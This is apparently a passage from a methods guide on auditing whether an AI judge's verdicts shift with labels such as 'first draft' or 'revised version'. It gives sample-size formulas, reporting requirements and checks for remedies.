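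The number of pairs depends on the smallest net shift worth detecting, $\delta$, and the share of verdicts expected to flip, $f$. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n \approx \frac{7.9f}{\delta^2}.$$

If 30% of verdicts flip, detecting a 12-point shift takes about 165 pairs. If 15% flip, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 475 pairs, or 2,375 calls over the five conditions. A pilot run of 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of $f$, the fraction of verdicts that flip.

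For direct scoring, the evaluator replaces $f$ with $s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the score change across texts. With $s = 0.5$, detecting an average change of 0.1 points takes about 200 texts. To audit a refinement label, the evaluator submits each answer four times without changing its text, once with no label, once with a code, once as a "first draft" and once as a "revised version", then compares the last two scores.

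The report should give the exact prompts, the model version and settings, the number of flips in each direction, and the net shift with a 95% interval. The invented example in the first section had 21 flips one way and 9 the other in 100 pairs. Its interval for the net shift runs from 1.5 to 22.5 points, which is too wide to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one. Zhou and colleagues use Wilson intervals for shares such as the flip rate, and in this example that interval is 22% to 40%. The report should also give the rerun's flip rate for comparison, and separate results for human-written and AI-written texts.

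The evaluator can then repeat the two labelled conditions with a remedy, such as a warning. A good result is a net shift whose whole interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 5 points either way. A shift that changes sign suggests overcorrection. The evaluator should also include some pairs in which one response is known to be better, and put each label on that response half the time, because a remedy could remove the shift by making the judge's choices more random.

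The audit has to use the same software as the real evaluation, and the evaluator should repeat it when the judge, the prompt or the software changes. In Popov's exploratory check, a large label effect nearly disappeared when only the software around the judge changed.
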